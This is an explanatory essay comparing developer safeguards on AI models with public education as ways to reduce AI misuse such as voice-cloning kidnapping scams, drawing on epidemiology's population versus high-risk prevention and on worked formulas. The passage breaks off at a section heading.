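# When Developer Safeguards Reduce AI Misuse More Than Public Education

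## How AI misuse reaches a target, and where it can be stopped

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines AI misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which leaves out accidents and incompetence. The misuser is the person who uses AI to harm someone else, and the target is the person harmed, who may never have used an AI system. Familiar cases include phone fraud with a copied voice, fabricated recordings of politicians, fake sexual images of real people and break-ins to computer networks.

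Developers can try to prevent such harm at the source with upstream safeguards, which are controls they apply to a model, or to access to it, before any output reaches a target. The other approach is education, which here means programmes that teach potential targets user literacy, the knowledge and habits that let a person recognise AI-enabled deception and act safely. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for American lawmakers, describes a similar choice, in which policymakers can defang the wolves or armour the sheep. It recommends armour where possible. But its armour includes security software and incident reporting as well as education, so the recommendation does not settle how safeguards compare with education. In a related public health debate, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose contrasted measures that lower everyone's risk a little with measures that find and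 treat only the people at greatest risk.

How much developer safeguards or public education can help depends on where each takes effect between the use of the model and the resulting loss, and on whether the target has a decision to make.

### From the model to the loss

One morning in May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, answered a call from an unknown number. A man told her that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, then played what sounded like the daughter crying for help. Del Mastro followed his orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several locations, Arshad (2026) reports in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*. The man then sent her to a grocery store to collect her daughter. When she found nobody there, she called her daughter, who had been at work the whole time.

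A loss like this one happens in seven steps: training, access, request, output, delivery, the target's decision and the loss itself. The first four happened before Del Mastro's phone rang. Arshad does not name the tool the callers used, so the account of those four steps covers voice-cloning services in general.

A developer first trains a model that can imitate a voice from a short sample. At this stage, the developer can leave harmful material out of the training data or train the model to refuse harmful requests. It can also try to remove a dangerous ability, though *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes such removal as technically elusive so far. None of this helps much with voice cloning, because the ability a scammer uses to fake a kidnapping is the same one the developer offers to audiobook narrators.

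Next the developer decides who gets access. A company that runs the model on its own servers can check customers' identities, keep risky functions for vetted users, or require proof that a voice's owner has agreed to have it cloned. But in March 2025, according to Arshad, four popular cloning products asked users only to tick a box attesting that they had the legal right to clone the voice. A developer can also give up control of access entirely by releasing an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers that encode what it learned in training) anyone can download and run. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) stress in the *International AI Safety Report* that nobody can recall such a model after release, and that its users can remove its safeguards far more easily than those of a model on a company's servers.

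The misuser then sends the model a request with a clip of the daughter, perhaps from a video she posted herself, and some words for the copy to speak. A developer that hosts the model can screen the request with a classifier, a second model that scores text or audio for likely harm, and can watch accounts for patterns of abuse. But the request may look innocent, because a radio dramatist might also want a frightened young woman telling her mother she loves her.

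A scheme does not depend on a single request. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, divides fraud into six stages at which a criminal might want a model's help: planning, researching targets, falsifying identities or documents, engaging with the target, evading detection, and scaling up. A refusal at one stage may delay the misuser by only an afternoon, so it makes sense to count an attempt as stopped only if the misuser cannot complete it with the tools that the safeguard covers.

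The model now returns its output, in this case an audio file, and the developer has a last chance to filter it. The developer can also embed a watermark, a machine-readable sign that the audio is synthetic, but this protects people only if someone further along the path checks for it, which a frightened parent on the phone will not do.

Once someone sends AI-generated content to a target, the developer no longer controls it. Phone companies, messaging services and social networks can still close accounts, remove or label content, warn recipients and alert developers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodia-based network that used ChatGPT to write and translate messages, run false personas and forge documents. OpenAI began its investigation after a lead from WhatsApp, banned the accounts and shared information with other companies and the authorities. By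 then the network may have dealt with hundreds of targets. The ban came too late to be an upstream safeguard for those people, but it may have been one for people the network had not yet contacted.

User literacy comes in only at the sixth step, the target's decision. The main habits are to agree a family code word in advance, to hang up and ring the relative on a known number, and to treat urgency and secrecy as warning signs. Scammers work against all of these. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) breaks the typical scam into a "ping" (the first contact), a "zing" (enthusiasm or panic) and a "sting" (the money), and the zing is meant to stop the target from checking. Del Mastro's caller told her not to speak and asked whether anyone was with her. Protection at this step therefore depends on deception resistance, which is how well a person's judgement or a safeguard holds up against someone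 actively trying to fool it. A developer's product can also help here, since OpenAI sees people asking ChatGPT whether a message they have received is a scam.

Banks have a chance to step in at the last stage, when the victim loses money. In the summer of 2026, Angie McCaw of Smith Falls, Ontario, took a call from a man who sounded like her brother Mike and said he had caused a car crash. A supposed lawyer then asked for bail money. *'It sounded like my brother'* (Foran, 2026) reports that she withdrew $6,000 at her bank and handed it to a courier, then went back for another $6,250 from her line of credit. Foran treats AI voice cloning as the likely but unconfirmed method. A bank can question or delay a withdrawal like that. Once a courier has the cash, there is no transfer to reverse, and the only options are police work and perhaps compensation.

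McCaw discovered the fraud when she called her brother, just as Del Mastro did when she called her daughter. Making that call earlier would have saved each of them, and it was free and took a minute. That is a good argument for teaching people to make the check, but also a reason to doubt that they fail to make it because they don't know how.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) divides the path into only five stages: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Measures aimed at the first two change what AI can do or who has it, while measures aimed at the last three help society live with the AI that exists. Staff training against fraudulent emails is one of the paper's examples of the latter. The distinction between initial harm and impact is useful because a stolen password and what the thief later does with it may call for quite different remedies.

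People at different points along the path to a target know different things. A developer sees a great many requests but knows little about any of them. Del Mastro had only one call to judge, and she knew her daughter's number. Curl and Rozenshtein conclude that, in general, upstream measures are blunter and suit harms that can be recognised without context. Such measures are therefore very well suited to stopping sexual images of children and poorly suited to stopping cloned voices.

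### What the target's judgement decides

Whether fraud or impersonation succeeds depends on the target's judgement. The scheme fails if the target does not believe the caller, or believes him but checks anyway. The person deceived may not be the one who loses money. Arshad recounts how a finance worker in Hong Kong paid out about $25.6 million of his employer's money in 2024 after a video call on which every other participant was a fake. He had suspected phishing at first, but dropped the idea because he recognised the faces and voices.

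Political deception targets a decision that many people make together. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein et al., 2023) lists what a propagandist needs: a model, access to it, a way to distribute the content, and readers whose beliefs it changes. Education works on readers' beliefs, one reader at a time. But a voter who recognizes a forged recording still lives under the government that other voters elect, and one voter's mistake will hardly ever change a result, so the ability to spot fakes protects voters only if enough of them have it. People can also become too suspicious. Bernardi and colleagues point to the "liar's dividend", the advantage a politician gains when the public is so used to fakes that genuine evidence is easy to dismiss.

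In other cases, the harm doesn't depend on anything the target decides. A woman whose classmate turns her holiday photograph into a sexual image is never sent a message she could doubt or asked for a payment she could refuse, and the image harms her even if viewers know it is fake. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Patients also have no decision to make when their hospital's computers go down. Software updates, offline backups and emergency power may protect them, but the hospital has to provide these, however well informed its patients are.

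The name of a crime does not always show whether the target's decisions can affect it. An attack on a hospital may start with a fraudulent email to a member of staff, whose judgement then matters a good deal, or with a software flaw that lets the attacker in without deceiving anyone. A blackmailer who threatens to publish a fake image leaves the target to decide whether to pay, and advice could help her make that decision, but she has nothing to decide when the image is simply published.

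### A formula for the comparison

A simple formula puts safeguards and education on the same scale. It is this reference's own bookkeeping, not a finding from the literature:

**expected harm = A × [1 − c(1 − s)] × v(1 − r·e) × L**

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | number of misuse attempts |
| c | coverage: the share of attempts that a safeguard stops at the tools where it is in force |
| s | substitution: the share of blocked misusers who do the same harm with another model, or with no AI at all |
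| v | chance that an untrained target is deceived |
| r | share of targets whom education reaches |
| e | fraction by which education cuts their chance of being deceived |
| L | loss from each successful attempt |

The first bracket is the number of attempts that remain after the safeguard. The safeguard blocks cA of A attempts, but a share s of those blocked return by another route, so it prevents c(1 − s)A. Such substitution is a realistic possibility, since OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that misusers may already use different models at different points in one operation. The second bracket is the average probability that a target is deceived. This probability is v for targets education doesn't reach and v(1 − e) for those it does. Education reaches a share r of targets, so the average is v(1 − r·e).

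Suppose, with invented numbers, that misusers make 1,000 calls, one untrained target in ten is deceived, and each success costs $5,000. Without protection, the expected harm is $500,000. If a safeguard blocks half the calls and 40 per cent of the blocked misusers find another tool, 700 calls get through, 70 succeed, and the harm falls to $350,000. If education instead reaches 30 per cent of targets and halves their chance of being deceived, all 1,000 calls get through, 85 succeed, and the harm is $425,000. The safeguard therefore prevents more harm in this case. But if 80 per cent of blocked misusers find another tool, the safeguard leaves $450,000 of harm and education prevents more. The two prevent equal harm when 70 per cent find another tool.

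With all the measures in place, the expected harm in the original example falls to $297,500. This remaining harm is called the residual risk.

A and L include the effects of platforms and banks. A platform that closes scam accounts lowers A, and a bank that holds back a payment lowers L. Either change reduces harm by the same proportion whether safeguards or education is in use, so it does not change how the two rank.

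When the target has no decision to make, v is 1 and e is 0. Here v is 1 because the harm from a completed attempt doesn't depend on the target's judgement, not because she is always fooled. The formula becomes A × [1 − c(1 − s)] × L, which has no term for education. Any safeguard that permanently stops anyone therefore does more than education, though it may still do very little.

The formula assumes that misusers who switch tools remain as dangerous as before, which understates the benefit of safeguards if the second tool is worse. It also assumes that safeguards stop typical attempts. If they mostly stop clumsy misusers, the remaining attempts will be more convincing than average, and the benefit will be smaller than c(1 − s) suggests. Education is likewise less effective if a course mainly attracts cautious people who would have hung up anyway.

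With those reservations, the comparison between safeguards and education depends on whether c(1 − s) is larger than r·e. It also depends on the burdens each imposes, which the formula leaves out. Safeguards cost developers money and burden legitimate users with false refusals, which are legitimate requests blocked by mistake. Education takes time from everyone who attends, including the many people whom no scammer will ever call.

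## Population-wide and high-risk prevention in epidemiology

Public health has a similar difficulty, because most people who eat less salt to avoid a heart attack would not have had one anyway, at least not for many years. In 1985 Geoffrey Rose, then at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, explained why it can still make sense to ask everyone to eat less salt.

### Causes of cases and causes of incidence

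Rose thought doctors were right to ask why a particular patient got a disease, but that the question was incomplete, because the causes of cases (why one person falls ill and a neighbour does not) can differ from the causes of incidence (why a population has many new cases or few). He compared the blood pressure of middle-aged men among Kenyan nomads and London civil servants. Individuals varied proportionally about as much in each group, perhaps for similar, mainly genetic, reasons. But the whole London distribution was higher, and hypertension was common there and absent among the nomads. A researcher could explain every difference in blood pressure among the civil servants and still not know why hypertension was so common in London.

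A cause is especially hard to identify when everyone is exposed to it. Rose pointed out that if everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, researchers comparing sick people with healthy ones would conclude that lung cancer is a genetic disease, because the two groups would differ only in susceptibility.

Each kind of cause has its own kind of prevention. A high-risk strategy finds the people at greatest risk, usually by screening, and intervenes only with them. A population strategy lowers risk a little for everyone, without first finding out who is at high risk.

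The high-risk strategy appeals to both doctors and patients. In one trial, Rose's team screened about 20,000 London civil servants, picked out some 1,500 smokers with other signs of heart or lung risk, and counselled a random half of them to stop. Rose called the results excellent and attributed them to the men knowing they had a special reason to quit. Concentrating on a few people also makes good use of scarce staff, and if the treatment has side effects, only people with a lot to gain are exposed to them.

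The high-risk strategy relies on screening, which is costly and has to be repeated. The people who turn up are often those at least risk, and the strategy misses everyone whose risk does not stand out. It also leaves the underlying causes alone, so every generation produces new susceptible people to find. Those it identifies are asked to eat, drink or smoke differently from their friends, which is hard to keep up.

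Rose used figures on Down's syndrome to show how many cases can occur outside the high-risk group. A mother aged 45 or over had nearly fifty times the risk of a mother under 30 (34.6 affected babies per 1,000 births against 0.7). Yet mothers under 30 had 78 per cent of all births and 51 per cent of the affected babies. Mothers of 40 and over had 1 per cent of births and 13 per cent of the affected babies, so screening only them would have missed 87 per cent of cases.

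A population strategy can reach those cases, and a small shift can have a large effect. Using data from the Framingham Study, a long-running study of heart disease in an American town, Rose calculated that lowering everyone's blood pressure by 10 mm Hg would cut the deaths attributable to blood pressure by about 30 per cent. The strategy also gets easier with time, because people need little effort to stay protected once not smoking is normal or food companies have changed their recipes.

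The main weakness of population-wide prevention is what Rose called the prevention paradox, in which a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person in it. Patients therefore have little reason to take part. Doctors get discouraged too. Rose knew many who gave anti-smoking advice enthusiastically until they saw that no more than 5 or 10 per cent of their patients quit.

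A small harm can easily outweigh a small benefit. In a World Health Organization trial, the cholesterol-lowering drug clofibrate seems to have killed more people than it saved, although it caused fatal complications in only about one person in 1,000 each year. Rose therefore argued that removing an abnormal exposure, such as cigarette smoke, can be presumed safe, but that advocates of adding a new protection, such as a drug for everyone, must first show that it is safe.

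### When each strategy prevents more

Suppose that 5,000 people in a population of 100,000 have a 10 per cent risk of some harm and the rest have a 1 per cent risk. A high-risk strategy that halves the risk in the smaller group prevents 250 cases, while a population strategy that cuts everyone's risk by a fifth prevents 290. If the smaller group's risk is 40 per cent instead, the high-risk strategy prevents 1,000 cases and the population strategy prevents 590.

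| | High-risk group at 10% | High-risk group at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Cases without prevention | 1,450 | 2,950 |
| Share of cases in the high-risk group | 34% | 68% |
| Prevented by halving the high-risk group's risk | 250 | 1,000 |
| Prevented by cutting everyone's risk by a fifth | 290 | 590 |

The prevention paradox is visible in these numbers. When individual risk in the high-risk group is 10 per cent, the population strategy prevents 290 cases, 190 of them among low-risk people, whose individual risk falls from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent. One in 500 of these low-risk people benefits from taking part, compared with one in 20 participants in the high-risk strategy.

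A general rule needs four quantities. Let q be the share of all cases that arise in the high-risk group, d the share of that group whom the programme finds and persuades to take part, h the proportion by which it cuts their risk, and u the proportion by which the population measure cuts everyone's. The high-risk strategy prevents a fraction q × d × h of all cases, and the population strategy prevents a fraction u. Targeting therefore prevents more when

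**q × d × h > u**

With the effects in the example (h = 0.5 and u = 0.2) and perfect detection, targeting prevents more cases than the population strategy once the high-risk group has more than 40 per cent of the cases. That happens when its members' risk passes about 12.7 per cent, so the population strategy was only narrowly better at 10 per cent. Poor detection favours the population strategy. Even when the group's risk is 40 per cent, targeting prevents fewer cases if it reaches less than 59 per cent of the group.

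A large risk does not guarantee a large h. *The High-benefit Approach* points out that people at high risk are not always the ones who benefit from treatment.

Epidemiologists have a standard measure of how much of a disease a risk factor accounts for, the population attributable fraction (PAF). It is the share of cases that would not occur if the exposure disappeared, assuming that the exposure really causes them. The usual formula dates from 1953 and carries the name of its inventor, Levin, as *An illustration of and programs estimating attributable fractions in large scale surveys* explains:

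**PAF = p(RR − 1) / [1 + p(RR − 1)]**

Here p is the share of the population with the exposure, and RR is the relative risk, which is exposed people's risk divided by everyone else's. If an exposure explains the small group's 10 per cent risk, then p is 0.05, RR is 10 and the PAF is 0.45/1.45, or 31 per cent. This is below the group's 34 per cent share of cases because 50 of its 500 cases would have happened even at ordinary risk. If the group's risk is 40 per cent instead, the PAF is 66 per cent. The PAF is the largest share of cases that a high-risk strategy can prevent if it can only lower people's risk to that of everyone else.

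Health planners use the population attributable fraction to choose which risk factors to tackle, according to *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction* (Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024). But the formula is reliable only without confounding, as *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* warns. If exposed people also differ in some other way that raises their risk, a simple comparison attributes cases to the exposure that it did not cause. The formula also can't be applied using data from Rose's imaginary country alone, where everyone smokes. With p at 1 and a relative risk of 10, smoking would account for 90 per cent of lung cancer, but the relative risk could not be estimated without non-smokers for comparison.

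### What researchers found when they compared the strategies

Much of the evidence concerns heart disease, and most of it comes from models. Emberson, Whincup and colleagues (2004), in *Evaluating the impact of population and high-risk strategies for the primary prevention*, estimated how much each strategy could reduce major cardiovascular disease in middle-aged British men. Giving several heart drugs to the 6 per cent at highest risk would have cut it by at most 11 per cent. Treating the top 26 per cent would have cut it by 34 per cent, though treating that many men is barely a targeted strategy. Lowering average cholesterol and blood pressure by 10 per cent across all the men could have cut it by 45 per cent.

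Rose compared population-wide prevention with treating people whose cholesterol passed a fixed threshold. Doctors have since learned to combine age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol into one estimate of risk, so in *Revisiting Rose*, Manuel, Lim and colleagues (2006) called for a fresh look at his conclusion. A better estimate should raise q, because the people it identifies will include more of the future cases.

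In *The relative merits of population based and targeted prevention strategies*, Zulman, Vijan and colleagues (2008) simulated more than 100 million Americans aged 30 or over with no history of cardiovascular disease. Treating the quarter with the highest levels of LDL, the harmful kind of cholesterol, prevented 0.79 million heart attacks and similar events over five years. Treating the quarter with the highest overall risk prevented 1.56 million. A moderately intensive treatment for everybody prevented 1.87 million, but doctors had to treat 62 people to prevent one event, compared with 19 under the risk-based strategy. Even slight side effects could make targeted treatment better than treating everybody.

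In the worked example, suppose that either measure harms one participant in 1,000 as badly as the disease would. The population strategy then harms 100 people, and its net benefit falls from 290 cases to 190. The high-risk strategy harms five, and its net benefit falls from 250 to 245. The high-risk strategy has the larger net benefit once the rate of harm passes about one in 2,400.

Cooney, Dudina and colleagues (2009), in *Re-evaluating the Rose approach*, reached a conclusion closer to Rose's. They used data on 109,954 people from six European studies. If cholesterol, blood pressure and the number of smokers each fell by 10 per cent, the population strategy would save 9,125 lives per million people over ten years. A polypill, which combines several heart drugs in one tablet, would save 1,861 if a fifth of high-risk people took it and 7,452 if four-fifths did. At that rate, about 98 per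 cent of them would have to take the pill for it to save as many lives as the population strategy, even assuming that nobody missed a dose. But Cooney's team, like Emberson's, assumed the 10 per cent falls would happen, and getting a whole country to change its diet is the difficult part of the population strategy.

Better prediction helps only modestly. Rose cited a British study in which men with both risk factors and early signs of heart disease made up 2 per cent of participants and had 12 per cent of the heart attacks, but 78 per cent of these men had no heart attack in five years. Genetic information adds a little. *Polygenic risk scores in cardiovascular risk prediction* models the effect of adding scores that sum up many small genetic influences, in a British population of 100,000 adults aged 40 to 75. Doctors would move 3,115 more people into the high-risk group, of whom about 357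 would have a heart attack, stroke or similar event within ten years. Doctors would therefore catch about 7 per cent more future cases than they would without the scores, but they would also label as high-risk some 2,750 people who would have no such event in that time.

The size of a high-risk group can matter more than how risky its members' behaviour is. Mannan (2020), in *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population*, estimated that cutting smoking to 10 per cent across the whole population would add 0.31 years to men's average life expectancy and 0.18 years to women's. Making the cut only among people with mental illness, who are 17.5 per cent of adults, would add 0.28 and 0.21 years. Making it only among homeless people would add just 0.05 and 0.06 years, although 77 per cent of them smoke, because they are less than 0.5 per cent of the population. Combining the population-wide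 cut with the one among people with mental illness gave the largest gains, 0.53 and 0.36 years.

Mannan's finer comparisons are unreliable because the margins of error overlap widely and some results for the smallest groups are impossible. For example, Mannan estimates that men's average life expectancy would rise by 0.26 years if every prisoner quit, but prisoners are so few that each would have to gain about 70 years of life to produce that increase.

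*Population-level effectiveness of alternative approaches to preventing mental disorders in adolescents* (Skinner, Occhipinti and colleagues, 2023) modelled mental disorders among people aged 12 to 24 and compared three approaches: universal programmes for all young people, selective programmes for those with a risk factor but no symptoms, and indicated programmes for those who already have mild symptoms. Earlier trials suggested that these cut individual risk by about 21, 44 and 31 per cent respectively. In the model, the share of young people with a disorder fell from 7.80 per cent to 6.55 per cent with universal programmes, 7.17 per cent with selective ones and 5.93 per cent with indicated ones.

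The programmes with the largest effect on each participant therefore had the smallest effect on the population. Most known risk factors less than double a young person's risk, and those that more than triple it affect roughly a tenth of young people or fewer. Indicated programmes do not have this problem, because Skinner's team assumed that everyone who develops a disorder has mild symptoms first, which makes q equal to 1 in the inequality. A high-risk strategy can therefore outperform a population strategy if people receive it after showing a warning sign that precedes every case.

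*The population and high-risk approaches to prevention* (Mackenbach, Lingsma and colleagues, 2013) identified 22 preventive measures introduced in the Netherlands between 1970 and 2010, and estimated that together they avoided about 16,000 deaths a year. High-risk measures such as cancer screening and treatment for high blood pressure produced about a quarter of the total health gain. Tobacco control and road safety contributed the most. These figures depend on which measures the Dutch chose and how hard they pursued them, so they do not show which approach could have achieved more with equal effort.

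### Objections to the population strategy

Bruce Charlton, an early critic, argued in 1995 that Rose had no direct evidence that the causes of cases differ from the causes of incidence. According to the UMass Boston course notes *Fundamental ideas and basic vocabulary*, Charlton also rejected comparing a population to a patient and feared that Rose's approach would bring government into too many parts of people's lives.

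The complaint about evidence is only partly fair. Rose's example of a country where everyone smokes is enough to show that the two kinds of cause can differ, but finding out how often they do requires research on each disease. Separately, the Dutch record shows that measures for everyone can save many lives. Charlton's worry about government is harder to answer, because counting the cases prevented can't tell us how much interference people should accept.

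UMass Boston's notes also cover a 2005 article by Buetow and Docherty, who thought that population health was distracting family doctors from their patients, and that small untested changes might do more harm than good when applied to millions. A student replies in the notes that Rose never asked doctors to choose. Rose wrote that the two strategies seldom need to compete, though he gave priority to the causes of incidence. In the worked example, doing both prevents 490 cases, far more than either alone. The warning about harm is a good one, but Rose had already given it when he discussed clofibrate.

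Heath (2006), in *Combating Disease Mongering*, complained that people had accepted Rose's argument but forgotten his warnings. Drug companies profit when more people are classed as at risk, and European guidelines could classify 76 per cent of adults in one Norwegian county that way. Heath wanted to revive Rose's distinction between removing a hazard and medicating healthy people, because mass medication leaves the hazard in place.

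In *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, the philosopher Stephen John recalls an epidemiologist who gave a stirring talk about population strategies, then complained that a friend had been unlucky to be fined for driving just over 80 on the motorway. The epidemiologist asked why anyone bothered with people like his friend instead of boy racers. John thinks this reaction isn't simply irrational, because people have two real duties, to help those in most danger and to do the most good overall, and these sometimes conflict.

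In the worked example, when the high-risk group is at 10 per cent, choosing the population strategy over the high-risk one means 40 fewer cases in total but 150 more among the 5,000 people who were already in most danger. John offers no rule for settling conflicts between reducing total cases and protecting the people most at risk. Using both measures eases the conflict where there is money to do so.

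### Two risk distributions in AI misuse

In heart disease, the people who carry the risk are also the people who suffer the harm. In AI misuse, risk varies separately across two groups. Potential targets differ in how likely they are to be harmed, and people with access to AI differ in how likely they are to misuse it. Population-wide and high-risk prevention can each apply to either group.

| | Population strategy | High-risk strategy |
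|---|---|---|
| Potential targets | A public campaign about family code words | Coaching for people who have already lost money to fraud |
| Potential misusers | A filter on every user's requests | Bans for accounts that show signs of abuse |

Choosing between safeguards and education therefore differs from choosing between a population strategy and a high-risk one. For potential targets, though, any upstream safeguard works like a population measure, because it lowers the danger for people nobody has identified as at risk, including those who would never attend a course.

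Rose's distinction between causes of cases and causes of incidence applies well to AI misuse. A study of parents who received cloned-voice calls might find that those who paid were more prone to panic or less able to reach their children. These differences would be causes of cases, but they would not explain why such calls had become common, because cheap voice cloning exposes almost every parent alike.

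Dockweiler, Westfeld and Schulenkorf (2026), in *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention*, make a similar argument about AI systems that tailor health advice to each user. Such a system can tell a drinker that alcohol is too easy to buy nearby, but this does not make alcohol harder to buy. A chatbot that taught people to spot scams would have the same limit, however well it adapted each lesson, because it would not reduce the number of scammers calling.

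Rose's presumption that removing a hazard is safe applies less well to AI safeguards. A developer who stops users from cloning other people's voices is, in a sense, removing a new exposure. Unlike cigarette smoke, which nobody needs, cloned voices are useful to some people, such as audiobook narrators, so a safeguard can cause harm by refusing legitimate requests.

The risk of AI misuse is concentrated entirely among misusers, but they are hard to identify. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of a million users are misusers, and that a detector catches 99 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 99 misusers and 9,999 innocent people. A developer could reasonably look more closely at all of these accounts, but it could hardly ban them all.

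Skinner's result suggests looking for warning signs in what targets are doing rather than in who they are. A large cash withdrawal like Angie McCaw's is one such sign, and a question at the counter can protect people of any age or education if the fraud depends on a withdrawal there.

The biggest difference is that misusers adapt, for example by switching to other targets. Treating one patient with a statin does not raise anyone else's cholesterol. In the earlier example of 1,000 scam calls, training 30 per cent of targets cut the number of successful calls from 100 to 85, provided that the callers dial at random. If they can identify and avoid trained people, 100 calls succeed again. The trained people are then completely safe, but successful calls to untrained people rise to 100, from the 70 expected with random dialling.

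Callers can rarely tell this much about a stranger, and if enough people were hard to fool, some scammers might give up. A population strategy aimed at targets also leaves scammers fewer unprotected people to switch to. Safeguards face a similar problem when blocked misusers turn to another tool, much as suicide researchers ask whether people who lose access to one method will use another. In either case, h and u can shrink once misusers adapt. A trial of a scam-awareness course, or data from a filter's first month in use, measures the effect before misusers have had time to do so.

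## How much a protective measure asks of each person

A public campaign about family code words and a filter on every AI user's requests are both population strategies, but they differ in agency demand, which is how much attention, skill, time or money a person must supply before a measure protects them. The filter can protect a woman who has never heard of it, while the campaign protects her only if she notices the advice, agrees on a code word with her family and remembers to ask for it when a stranger plays her a sobbing copy of her daughter's voice.

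### A second scale alongside Rose's

Adams, Mytton and colleagues (2016) make the same point in *Why Are Some Population Interventions for Diet and Obesity More Equitable* about Change4Life, an English government mass-media campaign that explained the harms of excess weight and suggested simple ways to eat better and move more. Change4Life followed Rose in addressing everybody, but advice lowers risk only for people who act on it.

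Adams and colleagues place every public health measure on two continuous scales. One runs from population measures to high-risk ones, and the other runs from low agency to high agency, where agency means the personal resources that people must use to benefit. When bakers put less salt in bread, their customers eat less salt without deciding anything, so the measure is at the low end of the agency scale. Measures can also fall between the two ends of a scale. For example, a planning rule that keeps takeaways away from schools targets children but involves no screening, so it falls between a population measure and a high-risk one.

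### The leaflet and the flour

Their main example is folic acid, the synthetic form of vitamin B9, which lowers the risk that a baby will have a neural tube defect such as spina bifida. A health service could send a leaflet recommending supplements to women who are trying to conceive, or the government could have millers add folic acid to all commercial wheat flour.

For the leaflet to work, a woman must see it, read it, understand it, buy the supplements and take them. Suppose a fifth of the remaining women drop out at each step. Of 1,000 women, 800 see the leaflet, 640 read it, 512 understand it, 410 buy the supplements and 328 take them. If the flour is fortified instead, the women only have to keep eating foods made from it, and 800 of the 1,000 do.

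**Leaflet: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33**

**Flour: 0.8**

Adams's team assumed a 20 per cent loss at each step to show how losses multiply, but real losses will differ from step to step. The women who get as far as the chemist's, for example, may be so determined that nearly all of them take the tablets. Losses multiply whatever the rates are, which explains why improving a leaflet can be disappointing. Even if a better writer made the leaflet clear to everyone who read it, only 410 women would take supplements, about half the number the flour reaches.

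But the two measures don't give each woman the same benefit. The British government recommends a supplement of 400 micrograms a day, and flour fortified to the new British standard contains 250 micrograms per 100 grams. A woman would have to eat 160 grams of that flour every day to match the supplement, even if baking destroyed none of the vitamin. In the illustration, the leaflet would do more good overall if each woman who took the tablets gained more than about 2.4 times as much as each woman who ate the flour. A measure with high agency demand can therefore still do more good if it helps each person who follows it enough, and a measure that reaches fewer people may also cost less for each case it prevents.

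### What happened with folate, salt and traffic

Measured losses can be as large as the invented ones. Haslam (2026), in *Folic acid before pregnancy*, describes a study in Calabria, Italy, where awareness of folic acid was high but only 25.8 per cent of pregnant women had started supplements at least four weeks before conception, so most of the loss came after the women had heard the message. In *Folic acid supplementation and social deprivation*, a high proportion of women reported taking supplements at some point in pregnancy, but fewer than half took them in the early weeks, when they matter most.

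A large part of the difficulty is that people have to act before they know they need the protection. A woman whose pregnancy is a surprise cannot go back and start taking tablets a month before she conceived. Relatives likewise have to agree on a family code word before a scammer calls.

The Lancet review *Folic acid* (2006) found that most European countries had recorded no recent decline in neural tube defects despite campaigns promoting supplements. This is a poor result for a correct and fairly simple message, although the rate might have risen without the campaigns.

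More than 60 countries add folic acid to flour, some by law and some voluntarily. From December 2026 UK law requires it in non-wholemeal wheat flour, and the Food Standards Agency's *Folic acid* (2026) estimates that this will cut neural tube defects by about 20 per cent. The fortified flour should reach most people, because 99 per cent of British households buy bread and 76 per cent of people eat white bread. Fortification requires almost nothing of the people it protects, but it can take a long time to introduce. The UK government's scientific advisers first recommended it in 2006, twenty years before the requirement takes effect. Ireland, which has more of these defects than the European average, opened a consultation on compulsory fortification only in July 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Government proposes fortifying flour with folic acid to reduce birth defects* (2026).

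Salt is even harder for a person to avoid by effort alone, because most of it comes in packaged food and restaurant meals. *A Framework for Public Health Action* (Frieden, 2010) recommends taking it out before the food is sold, and cites Finland, where sodium intake fell by about 25 per cent in 30 years. Other things about Finnish diets will have changed in that time, so the change in recipes may not explain the whole fall.

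For injuries, the clearest example is traffic calming, such as speed humps, which slows drivers whether or not a child has learned to cross the road safely. *The effects of public health policies on health inequalities in high-income countries* (Thomson, Hillier-Brown and colleagues, 2018) describes a British study in which child pedestrian casualties fell significantly in a more deprived area after traffic calming. This is a single study, and Thomson's team rated the review that contained it as low in quality.

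### Frieden's pyramid

Frieden, then director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, arranged public health measures in a five-tier pyramid. Measures at the base have the greatest potential effect on a population because they reach more people and require less effort from each person.

| Tier | Examples | What each person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (top): counselling and education | Advice on diet and exercise | Change a habit and keep it changed |
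| 4: clinical care | Drugs for high blood pressure | Keep taking them |
| 3: long-lasting protection | Vaccination, colonoscopy | Turn up once, or every few years |
| 2: changing the context | Fluoridated water, less salt in packaged food | Almost nothing |
| 1 (base): socioeconomic factors | Less poverty, better schooling | Nothing specific to health |

Frieden places a measure in the second tier if people would have to make a significant effort not to benefit from it. Fluoridated water easily qualifies because it is hard to avoid when it comes out of the tap. A town without fluoridated water can only encourage people to brush their teeth.

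The evidence for putting education at the top varies in strength. Clear, personal advice from a doctor doubles the quit rate among smokers who want to stop, but about 90 per cent of them still fail to quit. This is good evidence because these smokers were already motivated and informed. Frieden also notes that two-thirds of obese Americans had received advice to lose weight while the nation's calorie intake kept rising. This evidence is much weaker because nobody knows what they would have eaten without the advice.

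The pyramid describes a general tendency, and some measures don't fit it. A hard-hitting campaign against smoking is education, but if it makes smoking less acceptable, it also changes the context for people who never saw the advertisements. Education is also often popular for reasons unrelated to its effects. Frieden observes that school anti-smoking lessons attract more political support than tobacco taxes because hardly anyone objects to them, despite consistent evidence that the lessons do little or nothing. A government that wants to be seen acting on AI scams will be tempted to choose public education for the same reason.

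### Why advice can widen the gap between rich and poor

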